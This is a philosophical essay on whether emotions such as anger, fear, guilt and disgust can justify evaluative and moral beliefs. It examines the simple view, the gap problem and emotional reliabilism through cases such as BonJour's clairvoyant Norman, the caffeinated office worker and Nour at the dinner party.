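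Pryor pointed out that visual experiences don't face this question. In *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, Mitchell (2017) explains an argument of Brady's with the example of seeing an oak tree. Brady holds that it always makes sense to ask what justifies an emotion, and concludes that an emotion can never settle the matter for an evaluative belief the way seeing a tree settles whether there is a tree.

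Philosophers call this feature of emotions reason-responsiveness. Cowan takes it to include the claims that people have emotions on the basis of evidence and that others can ask what the evidence is. Someone may feel guilty because they believe they lied to their partner, and if they have no good grounds for that belief, something is wrong with the guilt as well.

An emotion can therefore fit its object and still be unjustified. In an example from Echeverri's *Emotional Justification* (2017), Carlos fears a small spider in his bathroom, although he remembers his therapist telling him that most spiders in New York City are harmless. Unknown to him, this spider is venomous, so his fear is fitting even though his evidence counts against it.

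If the man's anger needs a justification, it has to come from something other than the anger. That same thing may also justify his belief that the sneer was offensive, in which case the anger seems to add nothing. Deonna and Teroni compare an emotion, on this view, to a messenger who passes on news and whatever evidence the senders had for it, but has no evidence to add. They call such emotions epistemically redundant. Redundant emotions could still be useful in directing attention. Harrison, who rejects the available versions of emotional dogmatism, also allows that emotions might transmit justification to evaluative beliefs.

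### What justifies the anger?

Whether anger is redundant depends on what justifies it. Reliabilists say that seeing the sneer justifies the anger if sneers are a reliable sign of offence. But then any other reliable sign would justify it too. Suppose the colleague always taps a pen before insulting someone, and the man has come to feel angry at the tapping without knowing why. His anger would be justified on this account. Deonna and Teroni report that most philosophers in the field think this makes anger too easy to justify, and require the person to have some access to what makes the object of the anger offensive. There are three main accounts of this access.

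On the prior judgement view, the man first judges that the sneer is offensive, and this judgement justifies his anger. This is a demanding requirement, since people can apparently be angry at unjust treatment without having the concept of injustice. It also leaves the anger nothing to justify, because he already has a justified belief that the sneer was offensive before he gets angry.

On the less demanding prior impression view, the sneer strikes the man as offensive, and he gets angry in response. Some philosophers think that this impression is sensory, and that offensive things have a recognisable look, much as pine trees do to people who know them. Others think that it is more like an intellectual intuition. Müller (2021), in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, defends the general idea that awareness of value comes before emotion. If this is right, the anger is again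 redundant. Dogmatists hold that a seeming can justify a belief, and the sneer seemed offensive to the man before he was angry. Mitchell rejects this order and regards the evaluation as part of the emotion.

On the third account, which philosophers call the simple view, the man needs no earlier judgement or impression of value. He only needs to be aware of the ordinary features that make the sneer offensive in the circumstances, such as the curled lip, the timing and the presence of the manager. Peter Goldie, an early defender of the view, gave the example of maggots in a piece of meat, which justify disgust at it. Deonna and Teroni, who defended the view in a 2012 book, give the example of fear of a dog. If its big teeth and impulsive behaviour amount to a danger in the situation, awareness of them justifies the fear.

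Such a view has to explain why the man's anger counts as a response to an offence and not just to a curled lip. Deonna and Teroni suggest looking at what else would make a person angry. Jane gets angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if they had pushed her or read her private emails, but not if she had realised it was an accident or if they had apologised at once. This pattern suggests that she is responding to offence, even if she has not thought of it in those terms.

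Unlike the other two accounts, the simple view is compatible with emotional dogmatism. The features of the sneer could justify the man's anger, and his anger could then justify his belief. But Deonna and Teroni point out that if awareness of these features can justify anger without any prior impression of offence, it is unclear why it cannot justify the belief directly. They connect this worry with T. M. Scanlon's buck-passing account of value, on which the fact that something is good or bad gives no reason beyond those given by its ordinary features. On this view, the features provide all the justification, and the anger again only relays it.

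### The gap problem

Echeverri argues that the simple view is false as it stands, because awareness of the features is not enough to justify the emotion. Someone who knows that a glass contains H2O, but has never learned that H2O is water, is not entitled to conclude that the glass contains water. Similarly, someone could notice a dog's big teeth and erratic movements without being entitled to fear it. Some harmless dogs have big teeth, and some dogs move erratically because they are happy. Even if these features do make this dog dangerous, the person still has to connect them to the danger. Echeverri calls this the gap problem.

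An obvious way to close the gap is to add a background belief, but that belief needs its own justification. If I know that John's best friend is coming to a party, I can conclude that Pat is coming only if I also know that Pat is John's best friend. Likewise, the angry man could believe that sneering at someone who is admitting a mistake is offensive. Echeverri argues that the man's anger cannot justify this belief, because the anger only gives him access to the offensiveness of the sneer. If something else justifies the belief, then people can find out what is offensive without getting angry, and the emotion loses its special role. If nothing justifies it, the result is scepticism about value.

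Theorists who say that emotions are like perceptions still have to explain how people get from what they see to what they feel, and whether anything goes wrong in that process, because one perception can depend on another. An experienced birdwatcher can see that a bird is a canary, but only by seeing its colour and shape.

Echeverri's own solution relies on emotional dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond to certain features with certain emotions. Suppose you are looking at a gorilla in a zoo. You believe it is safely behind bars, and calmly judge that it is dangerous. Then you notice that the cage door is open, and you become afraid. You didn't need a special sense for danger, since anyone can see an open door. You also had a disposition to be afraid of gorillas in such circumstances. Your friend Peter, who has fed this gorilla ever since its mother abandoned it, has a different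 disposition. When he notices the open door, he thinks somebody might get hurt and rushes to close it, but he stays calm.

According to Echeverri, a basic emotion such as fear is justified only if the person meets three conditions:

- They are aware, or seem to be aware, of certain non-evaluative features of the thing.
- They have dispositions that would normally lead them from noticing those features to having the emotion.
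- They would experience this step as seamless.

The last condition is supposed to make the step permissible. A birdwatcher goes from a bird's colour and shape to the thought that it is a canary without noticing any gap, whereas a novice would have to guess or work it out. Similarly, you go from seeing the open door to being afraid without stopping to ask whether the gorilla is dangerous.

A critic could say that you must be relying on a hidden background belief about open cages. Echeverri replies that perception involves similar steps without such beliefs. When someone sees a red square and a blue circle, their visual system has to match each colour to the right shape. Nobody thinks the person first needs a justified belief about which colour goes with which shape.

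But a bad disposition can also produce a seamless step. The biased interviewer's suspicion of a woman candidate may come as smoothly as the birdwatcher's recognition of a canary. Echeverri claims only that the three conditions are necessary, and says that a full theory would have to distinguish good dispositions from bad ones. For instance, love often leads to unwarranted admiration, and timid people are afraid of harmless things. The birdwatcher's judgements are highly reliable as well as seamless. If dispositions are good because they are reliable, the solution is partly externalist, which Echeverri is willing to accept.

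The solution also covers fewer emotions than a theory of moral belief would need. Echeverri applies it to basic forms of fear, anger, disgust, joy and sadness, which evolved early and work quickly. Guilt and shame depend on moral and cultural assumptions and on a person's idea of themselves, so their justification depends on other beliefs. Anger at a sneer in a meeting probably also depends on other beliefs for its justification, because the man needs to understand what a sneer means and why the manager's presence matters.

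### Can an emotion depend on reasons and still add something?

Cowan accepts that people can be asked to give reasons for their emotions, but denies that this makes emotions redundant in justifying moral beliefs. At a work Christmas party, James tells some colleagues intimate details about his partner, who he knows would be horrified. Afterwards he is overcome with guilt. If someone asks him why, he can say that he broke his partner's trust. His guilt can justify him in believing that he acted wrongly only if he is justified in believing that he gave away her secrets. But this second belief is about what he did, not whether it was wrong. Cowan proposes that guilt depends on other justified beliefs for the facts but generates new justification for the moral conclusion. Cowan compares this to the view that minds depend on brains but are something more than brains.

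If James's guilt depends on a justified belief about what he did, the justification it provides is not strictly immediate, and guilt doesn't completely end the regress of reasons. It could still end the regress of evaluative reasons, because James would not need a further justified belief about what is right or wrong.

The proposal also explains why people defend their moral beliefs by citing facts rather than feelings. If James said only that he felt guilty, he would still have to explain his guilt. He may eventually run out of explanations, or argue in a circle by saying he feels guilty because he did wrong. Cowan replies that being justified is different from being able to show it. Most people could give only a circular defence of the belief that everything is identical to itself, but they are still justified in holding it.

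Cowan also questions whether perceptual experiences and other seemings can never be justified or unjustified. Suppose that Sherlock carelessly concludes, without justification, that Melanie's alibi is false. Given his other beliefs, it now seems to him that she is the murderer. It makes sense to ask him why she seems guilty, and the seeming does not justify him in believing that she is. If some seemings can be justified or unjustified, anger may be a seeming even though it can be too. Cowan does not rely on this point, however, since emotions could differ from perceptions in this respect and still justify beliefs as perceptions do.

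The harder question is whether James's guilt adds anything. Cowan says that James might feel guilty in light of background commitments, such as that his partner is deeply important to him and that trust is important in a relationship. According to Cowan, none of these directly supports the conclusion that James acted wrongly. But the commitment about trust, together with the fact that he broke his partner's trust, seems to give him a reason to think he acted wrongly, whether or not he feels guilty.

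Cowan admits in a footnote that a calm judgement arising from the same facts and commitments might do just as well, unless the feel of the emotion does the justifying. If it does, guilt has a special role, but the problem of the biased interviewer returns, because the interviewer's suspicion also has the right feel. A reliabilist could avoid that problem by saying that guilt justifies beliefs because it usually leads people from true beliefs about what they have done to true beliefs about whether it was wrong. But a calm process that did this equally well would justify those beliefs equally well. Cowan suggests that emotions might then matter mainly because they motivate people.

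### When nobody needs to ask why

Mitchell disputes Brady's claim that it always makes sense to ask for a justification of an emotion. It would be out of place to ask someone crying at a relative's funeral why they are sad about the death, and not only because it would be rude. An acquaintance who later asks the mourner why they are sad wants to know what has happened, and has nothing left to ask once they learn of the death. If the mourner were cheerful, it would make sense to ask why. In Mitchell's view, the mourner's grief already appears sufficiently justified, so an emotion can sometimes be a conclusive reason for an evaluative belief.

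A natural reply is that nobody asks why someone is grieving because everyone already knows that losing a relative is bad. Mitchell answers that the grief expresses something more personal, that this death is a loss for this mourner. That loss is hard to separate from the mourner's feelings.

This makes grief a poor model for moral emotions. Deonna and Teroni contrast a parent's pride in a daughter's graduation, which is appropriate partly because the parent is attached to her, with indignation at a father who has viciously beaten his toddler. The indignation would be appropriate even if the person who heard about the beating did not care about justice. Similarly, how someone feels seems to matter less to whether a sneer wronged them than to whether they have suffered a loss. The mourner's grief also still has a cognitive base, since it would no longer be justified if the mourner learned that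 the hospital had confused two patients and their relative was alive.

Mitchell has a separate explanation of why people so often ask for justifications of emotions. Emotions can go wrong in more ways than perceptions can. When I fear a house spider, it seems dangerous to me in particular, and I may be wrong about that even though the spider is dangerous to flies. Emotions also involve approval or disapproval, which ordinary seeing does not, and this is another possible source of error. These extra sources of error give people more reason to ask for justification, but they do not show that an emotion is never enough to justify a belief when nothing has gone wrong.

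### Can fear show that fear is merited?

Brady also argues from the neo-sentimentalist idea that to judge a dog dangerous is partly to judge that it merits fear. If my fear were a reason to believe that the dog is dangerous, it would therefore be a reason to believe that my fear is merited. Brady thinks that fear cannot be a reason to believe that it is itself merited. The same argument would apply to the man who cites his anger as evidence that the sneer was offensive.

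Mitchell concedes that the mere fact that I am afraid is poor evidence of danger, but argues that my experience when I am afraid gives me a reason. In that experience, a dog appears dangerous and I feel a disapproval that seems appropriate to it. Citing this experience is no more circular than citing a visual experience as a reason to believe there is a tree. Even so, a feeling of appropriateness is weak support, since it can also accompany the anger of someone who has drunk too much coffee.

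Cowan considers two ways an emotion might justify itself. In the first, the man's anger justifies his belief that the sneer was offensive, and this belief then justifies his anger, which seems to leave him with more justification than he started with. Cowan answers that the belief can only preserve the justification it got from the anger. The second, more direct way assumes that anything able to justify a belief must also be able to justify itself, if it is the kind of thing that needs justification. Cowan denies this by comparing emotions to a judge, who can sentence other people but not herself, and a Catholic priest, who can hear other people's confessions but not his own. These comparisons show that a power to confer a status on others need not extend to oneself, but they don't explain why emotions would be limited in this way.

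In a 2016 paper on objections from neo-sentimentalism, Cowan also discussed the claim, common to the prior judgement and prior impression views, that emotions always rest on states that already have evaluative content. Cowan thinks this claim begs the question against the thesis that people sometimes first become aware of a value through an emotion.

According to Cowan, neo-sentimentalism neither implies nor follows from the claim that emotions are answerable to evidence. Whether a sneer merits anger is a different question from whether the man has evidence that supports his anger. Cowan suggests that people may confuse the two questions. When the friend asks why the man is angry, she might want to know whether the sneer merited anger, not whether his evidence supported it. If so, the fact that people ask such questions would not show that emotions need epistemic reasons.

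This is hard to accept as a full explanation. Suppose a man is furious with a colleague because of a baseless rumour that she mocked him, and the rumour happens to be true. His anger is merited, but something still seems wrong with it, and the most natural explanation is that he had no good evidence that she mocked him.

### Judging the sneer calmly

If awareness of what makes a sneer offensive can justify the belief directly, internalists don't need to require a felt emotion. Mentalists can count this awareness as a justifier because it is a mental state. Accessibilists can too, because people can often report it, as the man does when he mentions the timing of the sneer and his manager's presence.

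Echeverri describes a man whose friend has offended him, but who is too happy to be angry with her because he has just learned that he won the lottery. Anger would still be justified. If the facts that would justify his anger also justify the belief that she offended him, he can justifiably believe this while feeling only joy. Emotional dogmatists can accept this, since they say only that emotions are one source of justification. But an internalist who accepts this can no longer treat a lack of feeling as a general reason to deny that a person, or a machine, has justified moral beliefs.

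However, the gap problem still applies to calm judgements. If the lottery winner isn't angry, something else has to lead him from what his friend did to the conclusion that it was offensive.

Deonna and Teroni set out an argument that only emotion can do this. Treading on someone's foot, reading their private emails, keeping them waiting for an hour at a doctor's office and ignoring them at work can all be offensive, but these acts have very few ordinary features in common. To have the concept of an offence, a person must be able to recognise new cases. They could not do this from a list of ordinary features, because innumerable combinations amount to an offence. On this argument, they are guided by the fact that all these things make them angry. Awareness of the features may justify the anger, but without the anger it would never justify the judgement that something is offensive. The anger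 would therefore not be redundant, even if the simple view is true.

Calm judgements are a problem for this argument. Peter knows the gorilla is dangerous without being afraid of it, and the lottery winner can recognise an offence without being angry. A defender could say that both men learned these concepts through earlier episodes of fear and anger. This is plausible, but it makes emotion necessary for learning the concepts, not for every justified judgement that uses them. Deonna and Teroni themselves distinguish the claim that emotions help people understand value concepts from the claim that emotions justify value judgements.

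People recognise a friend's face from new angles and after many years, although they cannot list the features they rely on, and they don't need a special emotion for each face. Someone might learn to recognise offences in a similar way, so their inability to list the features of an offence doesn't show that they must be relying on a feeling.

Neo-sentimentalists can answer that offences differ from faces because all that offences have in common is that they merit anger. If so, nobody could fully understand what an offence is without some idea of anger. But a person can have that idea without being angry. The lottery winner can judge that his friend's behaviour merits anger while he is too happy to feel any.

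## Disgust at a stranger: is reliability enough?

Reliabilists can easily distinguish between the two interviewers. Suspicion that comes from noticing evasive behaviour probably leads to true beliefs much more often than suspicion that comes from a bias against women. If so, only the observant interviewer's suspicion justifies the belief that the candidate is duplicitous, although the two feelings are the same. Harrison counts this as an advantage of emotional reliabilism over emotional dogmatism, but still rejects the theory because a process can apparently be reliable without justifying the beliefs it produces. This objection comes from general epistemology, where the standard examples don't involve emotions.

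### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour published the best-known example in 1980. In it, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether he or anyone else has this power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he simply finds himself believing this, without a vision or any other perception-like experience.

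Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, retells a similar story by Keith Lehrer about a man called Truetemp, who goes into hospital for what he thinks is routine brain surgery. The surgeon secretly fits a very accurate thermometer to his scalp and connects it to a device in his brain that gives him thoughts about the temperature. After he leaves, it strikes him that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes this without checking. Most people can't judge the temperature so precisely, and Truetemp has no reason to think that he can.

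According to the simplest form of process reliabilism, both men are justified, because a reliable process produced their beliefs. BonJour and Lehrer think neither man is justified.

BonJour argues for this by asking what Norman thinks of his own powers. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, so that belief is irrational and can't make his belief about the President rational. If he doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to treat his belief as an unfounded hunch and give it up. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" either way, and therefore unjustified. Srinivasan explains in *Radical Externalism* that BonJour thinks people have an epistemic duty to reflect critically on their beliefs. Someone who does this will not go on believing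 things that they know of no reliable way to find out.

Michael Bergmann states the underlying worry without mentioning duty. If a person isn't aware of anything in favour of a belief, from their own perspective it is no better than a stray hunch and would be true only by accident.

Zalabardo objects in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's arguments against externalism rely on a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility. One reason to question this conception is that a duty to reflect critically makes little sense for small children and animals, which Goldman says can have justified beliefs. Norman may be irresponsible not to stop and think, but that is a criticism of his behavior. A reliabilist can accept it and still say that his belief is well connected with the truth.

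Reliabilists can also agree that Norman is unjustified but explain why differently. Goldman's explanation is that Norman has a defeater. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed some sign of it by now, such as inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true when he checked them. He has noticed none, so he has good reason to think he has no such power. In Goldman's theory, this reasoning is a reliable process that was available to Norman and would have led him to give up the belief.

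Beddor tests the explanation by imagining Norman as a baby whose clairvoyance makes him believe that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to look for signs of clairvoyance, so the lack of them is not a defeater for him. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, or at least in a better position than the adult's. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) also explains the cases by appealing to defeat, after rejecting several other reliabilist replies.

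If this is right, Norman had some justification and lost it, so his case is compatible with the claim that a reliable process gives defeasible justification. BonJour thinks Norman never had any, and Kriegel thought the same about Mona and her spheres.

### The woman whose disgust is never wrong

Harrison gives an emotional version of Norman's case. Under usual conditions, a woman's moral disgust is completely reliable at picking out people with odious characters. She has no evidence for or against having this ability. She passes a stranger on the street, feels a wave of moral revulsion and comes to believe, correctly, that the stranger has an odious character. Harrison expects most people to say that she is still unjustified, just as they would say of an interviewer who has only a bad feeling to go on.

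This verdict would not help emotional dogmatists. The stranger seems odious to the woman, and she is aware of nothing that counts against her disgust, so dogmatists also have to say that she has some justification. They can more easily deny that Norman is justified, because he has only a belief and no experience that makes it seem true. If BonJour's reasoning applies to the woman, it supports a more demanding kind of internalism, like Kriegel's, on which she needs a reason to think that her disgust is reliable.

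A reliabilist could extend Goldman's explanation to her. An adult has good reason to doubt that anyone can read a stranger's character at a glance. If she could do this, she would probably have noticed by now that the people who disgusted her kept turning out to be cheats and bullies.

Goldman later suggested another explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls approved-list reliabilism. People form opinions about which ways of forming beliefs work well in the actual world, then judge an imaginary case by the approved or disapproved process it most resembles. Norman's clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people disapprove of, so they judge him unjustified even though they are told he is always right. Condemning a stranger on sight resembles prejudice. If readers judge the woman unjustified for this reason, their verdict is weak evidence against reliabilism,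 because it reflects how badly such judgements usually turn out.

Harrison thinks that a reliabilist about emotions can set the case aside for a different reason. Someone could hold that reliable emotions justify beliefs without holding that every reliable process does. The woman's success comes from clairvoyance. A person can't tell from a passing glance whether a stranger is cruel or dishonest, so her disgust is not an ordinary response to whatever makes the stranger odious. Harrison accepts that this makes the case emotional in name only.

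The woman bases her beliefs on disgust, and they are always true, so she meets emotional reliabilism's condition. To exclude her, a reliabilist has to add that the reliability must come from how the emotion itself works. Justification then depends on the source of the reliability as well as its degree, which is already a step away from the idea that reliability is enough.

The escape also depends on what sets off the disgust. If the woman were unconsciously responding to small cues in the stranger's face and manner, her emotions would explain her reliability after all, but it would be less obvious that she is unjustified. Srinivasan, for instance, thinks a dinner guest, Nour, is justified when she senses her host's racism from cues she cannot identify.

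### Do values cause emotions?

A reliabilist who sets the case aside assumes that emotions normally track values through features people can notice. According to the causal objection, emotions may not be able to track values at all. Reliabilism developed out of theories that explain a belief's justification by what caused it. These theories fit vision well, since a book on a table causes people to see it. It is much less clear that the offensiveness of a remark causes anything beyond what the words and tone of voice cause. Some philosophers think values have causal powers, but this is controversial. If values have none, emotions may lack the connection to them that a reliabilist theory needs.

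One of Harrison's two replies is that reliability does not require a causal connection. People reliably form true beliefs about numbers, such as that 3 is prime, although numbers presumably don't cause anything. Russ Shafer-Landau defended a reliabilist theory of moral knowledge in a similar way. The comparison shows that a causal connection isn't always necessary. But people usually have a calculation or proof to explain why they get mathematics right, and a reliabilist still needs to explain why beliefs about offence that are based on anger would often be true.

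The other reply explains how fear can be a reliable sign of danger even if danger, as a value, causes nothing. Values depend on ordinary features, so two dogs exactly alike in their teeth, temper and surroundings could not differ in how dangerous they are. The sharp teeth and snarling that make a dog dangerous also cause the fear. A barometer is similar in one respect, since its needle is a good sign of a coming storm because both depend on the air pressure, although the storm does not move the needle. Robert Audi gives this kind of account of moral properties, which on his view can play a part in causal relations through the non-moral properties that ground them.

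The second reply answers the objection, but it doesn't show that any particular emotion is reliable. An emotion is reliable only if the features that cause it are largely the same as the features that make it fitting. The biased interviewer's suspicion doesn't meet this condition. The reply also makes the disgusted woman's success harder to understand, because she isn't aware of any features that would make the stranger odious.

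### Strong coffee and stressful days

To answer this reply to the disgust case, Harrison needs an emotion that is reliable without clairvoyance. Suppose an even-tempered office worker buys a flat white every morning from a café she picks at random. Some of the cafés make very strong coffee, but she doesn't know this. Whenever she drinks one of these coffees, the caffeine makes her nervous about the day ahead. By coincidence, on almost every such morning there is something to be nervous about, such as a presentation to potential employers, a meeting with a cruel colleague or a serious performance review. She concludes that the event is worrying, and she is nearly always right.

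Harrison argues that a reliabilist can't dismiss this case by denying that it really involves emotion. The worker thinks about her day, feels nervous about it and forms a belief on that basis, and she has no special powers. But her beliefs are reliable only because she happens to consume a lot of caffeine on the right mornings. Harrison thinks her nervousness doesn't justify these beliefs, and concludes that emotional reliabilism is false.

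Whether the nervousness is reliable depends on what reliability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a frequency sense, which concerns what actually happens, from a propensity sense, which also considers what would happen in other possible situations. Suppose the worker drinks strong coffee on 50 mornings in a year, and on 48 of them something worrying lies ahead. In the frequency sense, her process is 96 percent reliable. But she picked the cafés at random, so the strength of her coffee had no connection with her diary. If a quarter of her working days include something worrying, we would expect strong coffee to coincide with such a day only about 12 or 13 times in 50. Her year could easily have gone differently, with most of her nervous beliefs false, so her nervousness is unreliable in the propensity sense.

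Reliabilists have good reason to prefer the propensity sense, since otherwise a long enough run of lucky guesses would count as a reliable process. Beddor reports that reliabilists most commonly require a high proportion of true beliefs across some relevant range of situations, such as those that could easily have arisen or those with normal conditions. Christensen's *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism* discusses a definition by Jarrett Leplin on which a reliable method would not produce or sustain false beliefs in normal conditions. The worker's nervousness probably fails this test too, because drinking strong coffee on a quiet day is normal.

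The caffeine's role is also a problem. Harrison writes that it directly causes the nervousness, but also that it helps the worker's emotional system track what is worrying about her day. If strong coffee would make her nervous about any day, her emotions are not tracking anything. If it would make her nervous only when something worrying lay ahead, it is making her more responsive to real features of her day, and her nervousness is reliable in the propensity sense as well. But then it is unclear why the caffeine should prevent her from being justified. Coffee that keeps a tired driver alert does not make the driver less justified in believing what they see.

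The case is also hard to judge because the worker knows that she has a serious performance review at three o'clock. This already gives her good grounds for thinking that the review is worrying, whether or not she feels nervous. To test emotional reliabilism, we have to ignore these grounds and consider only what the nervousness adds.

A better counterexample would make the connection stable. For example, the worker's manager could secretly make sure she gets a strong coffee before every stressful event and never on any other day. Her nervousness would then be reliable in both senses, though she would still contribute very little to its accuracy.

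### The demon who keeps Tim's feelings accurate

Carter, in *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem*, describes Tim, who feels fear when and only when something fearsome is present, and admiration when and only when someone or something admirable is present. The same goes for his other emotions. He always takes his feelings at face value, so his evaluative beliefs are as reliable as they could be. But without his knowledge, a benevolent demon is triggering each emotion at the right moment. If the demon stopped, Tim would go on trusting his feelings, and the beliefs he formed would be reliably false. Carter finds it implausible that Tim is even defeasibly justified.

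Unlike the worker's nervousness, Tim's feelings don't match values by coincidence, because the demon ensures that they are accurate. A reliabilist could answer that Tim's process should be judged by how it does in normal conditions, which don't include a demon's help. Beddor considers a similar reply to Truetemp, on which normal conditions are those in which a process can fulfil its function. That reply fails there because the surgeon designed the device to register the temperature, so the conditions in which it does this accurately are normal for it. The reply may work better for Tim's case, since his emotions presumably did not develop to work with a demon's help. But if the demon had kept everyone's emotions accurate throughout human history, its help would be harder to call abnormal.

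In Carter's view, Tim is unjustified because his success is not due to any competence of his own. Tim only trusts his feelings, and without the demon his beliefs would be false. We have to be careful with this test, because a short-sighted person would also get many things wrong without their glasses, and we don't conclude that they are unjustified when they wear them. The difference seems to be that glasses help a person's eyes respond to what is in front of them, whereas the demon does all the responding for Tim.

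Carter also describes an inverted version of the case, in which a man's emotions respond accurately to values without any help, but left to himself he would draw the wrong conclusions from them. When he was afraid of something fearsome, he would conclude that it was funny or disgusting, but a benevolent demon makes sure he concludes that it is fearsome. Carter thinks that this man is not justified either, and infers that an emotion justifies a belief only when the person exercises two skills. Generative emotional skill is the ability to respond to a value with the right emotion, and doxastic emotional skill is the ability to form the right belief from that emotion.

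Carter's proposal keeps the reliabilist's concern with truth but, like virtue reliabilism about knowledge, requires the reliability to belong to the believer. Harrison reaches a related view, on which the believer's competence has to be learned.

On Carter's account the office worker is unjustified, because she has no skill that makes her nervous on the right days. The account is harder to apply to the disgusted woman. Nobody is helping her, and her clairvoyance may be as much a part of her as eyesight is of other people. If so, testing her without it would be like testing someone's eyesight with their eyes shut. She might then have both of Carter's skills without knowing it.

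### Adding evidence

Juan Comesaña requires evidence instead of skill. He combines reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the person's evidence supports it. According to his evidentialist reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if the person bases it on evidence, and forming that belief on that evidence is a reliable type of process. Norman's clairvoyance is reliable, but he has no evidence that the President is in New York, so his belief is not justified.

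Harrison constructs an emotional version of the theory. An emotional experience can justify an evaluative belief if and only if:

- the content of the experience, meaning what it represents, is evidence for the belief;
- the person forms the belief on the basis of the experience; and
- forming the belief in this way is a reliable process.

Harrison assumes that the problem cases meet the basis and reliability conditions, and asks whether they meet the evidence condition. In this version of the theory, an emotion's content counts as evidence only if the person can become aware of it by reflection. Whether the cases meet the condition then depends on what the content of an emotion is, and the theory faces the dilemma that Harrison raised for restricted emotional dogmatism.

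If the content consists of the ordinary features that give a thing its value, the office worker and the disgusted woman have no evidence, because they probably can't identify the features their emotions are supposed to track. But someone in awe of a painting often can't identify them either, so too few beliefs are justified on this theory.

If the content of an emotion is the value itself, the theory justifies too many beliefs. The day seems worrying to the office worker and the stranger seems odious to the woman, so on this theory both have evidence for their beliefs.

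Evidentialist reliabilists could drop the awareness requirement and say, as mentalists do, that evidence consists of mental states. Harrison sets this option aside because many philosophers doubt that mentalism is a form of internalism. This is a weak reason, since a theory could be correct whatever we call it. But the change would not help with these cases, because disgust and nervousness are mental states, and so the woman and the office worker would still have evidence.

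Evidentialist reliabilists have a better answer about the office worker. Even if her nervousness is evidence, forming beliefs from it is not reliable in the propensity sense, so she fails the reliability condition. They can't say this about the woman, whose disgust is reliable by stipulation, but they could accept that she is justified. Norman has only a bare belief, whereas she has an experience that bears on what she believes. If Norman had vivid and accurate visions of the President in New York, it would be less obvious that he was unjustified. Many people will still find it hard to accept that the woman is justified in condemning a stranger on these grounds.

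Tim is a more serious problem for the theory. He has vivid emotions and bases his beliefs on them, and the demon makes this a reliable way for him to form beliefs. If emotions can be evidence at all, Tim has evidence, but adding evidence to reliability does not make the reliability his own.

### Making the process part of a person's character

John Greco's agent reliabilism is meant to do this. Greco thinks clairvoyance fails to justify Norman's belief because it is one of the "strange and fleeting processes" that do not belong to a person's cognitive character. A justified belief has to come from a stable and reliable disposition that is integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. A disposition is better integrated if it produces many beliefs, and if those beliefs are connected to the person's other beliefs and respond to evidence against them. Greco allows that clairvoyance could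 be a source of knowledge if it met these standards.

Beddor doubts that the standards exclude Norman. We can imagine Norman forming a clairvoyant belief every day, all of them consistent with what he learns in other ways. He may still ignore evidence that nobody is clairvoyant, but then the problem seems to be that he has a defeater, as Goldman said.

Under agent reliabilism, whether the disgusted woman's belief is justified depends on her history. If she has felt this kind of disgust only once or twice, and nothing she learned about the stranger would change her mind, then the disgust is not part of her cognitive character and doesn't justify her belief. But an agent reliabilist could say that she is justified if she has felt it every week since childhood and reconsiders when a friend she trusts speaks well of someone who disgusts her. It seems reasonable that her history should matter,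 though BonJour would say that she still needs a reason to trust the feeling.

Harrison thinks that agent reliabilism is wrong about the office worker. Her nervousness about a performance review interacts with her beliefs about her workplace, her relationships there and the importance of her career, so it seems well integrated even though it depends on the coffee.

Harrison supports this criticism with a new version of the biased interviewer case. Suppose that almost every professional woman whom the interviewer distrusts happens to be duplicitous. The interviewer's suspicion is now reliable, and it fits well with their other beliefs, such as that career-driven women are untrustworthy and that men have better characters. Agent reliabilists would apparently have to say that the suspicion justifies the interviewer's beliefs. Harrison finds this implausible and concludes that integration is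 too crude to separate good cases from bad ones. An agent reliabilist might object that our reaction is really to the interviewer's moral failings. Harrison answers that the office worker has no such failings, and her nervousness doesn't seem to justify her beliefs either.

Both criticisms are hasty. A suspicion that fits with a person's other prejudices may still not respond to evidence against it. If the interviewer read excellent references for a candidate and stayed just as suspicious, the suspicion would be poorly integrated by Greco's standards. Similarly, if the office worker learned that the review had been cancelled, the caffeine would probably keep her nervous, and she might start worrying about something else. Greco also requires a stable and reliable disposition, but in both cases the emotion is accurate only by coincidence.

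Harrison could remove the coincidence by supposing that a recruitment agency, unknown to the interviewer, always sends the firm dishonest women and honest men, and that the interviewer gives up a suspicion when there is strong evidence against it. The bias would then be reliable for as long as the firm uses the agency, and it would meet Greco's standards much better. But it still does not seem to justify the belief that a particular woman is duplicitous. Greco's standards concern how the suspicion is connected with the interviewer's other beliefs, while the fault lies in its connection with the candidate. The interviewer is responding to her being a woman, which is not what makes her duplicitous.

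## Nour at the dinner party: a reliable feeling with no reasons to point to

Nour's belief about her host responds to relevant signs, unlike the biased interviewer's suspicion. Nour is a young British woman of Arab descent who goes to dinner at the home of a white friend from university. The host, her friend's father, is polite, generous with the food and wine, and interested in her, and everyone gets on well. Yet she leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. When she replays the evening, she can't find anything he did that would support this. If someone pressed her, she would say she "just knows". In fact the host thinks Arabs are inherently fanatical, dangerous and backward. His racism showed in subtle cues, which Nour registered without being aware of them.

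Srinivasan argues that Nour's belief is justified because it comes from a sensitivity that reliably tracks whether the people she meets are racist. It would be odd to say that she should not have formed the belief or should now give it up. If she gave it up, she would seem to lose knowledge, which Srinivasan assumes requires justification. Nour would be better off if she knew that she had this sensitivity. For example, she could then hold her belief more securely against misleading evidence. But it doesn't follow that her belief is unjustified without that knowledge.

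### The parallel with Norman

BonJour argued that Norman the clairvoyant's belief is unjustified because Norman has no reason to think it comes from a reliable source. Many internalists consider this requirement too strong and ask only that a believer be aware of some ground for the belief. Norman has no such ground if his beliefs simply pop into his head.

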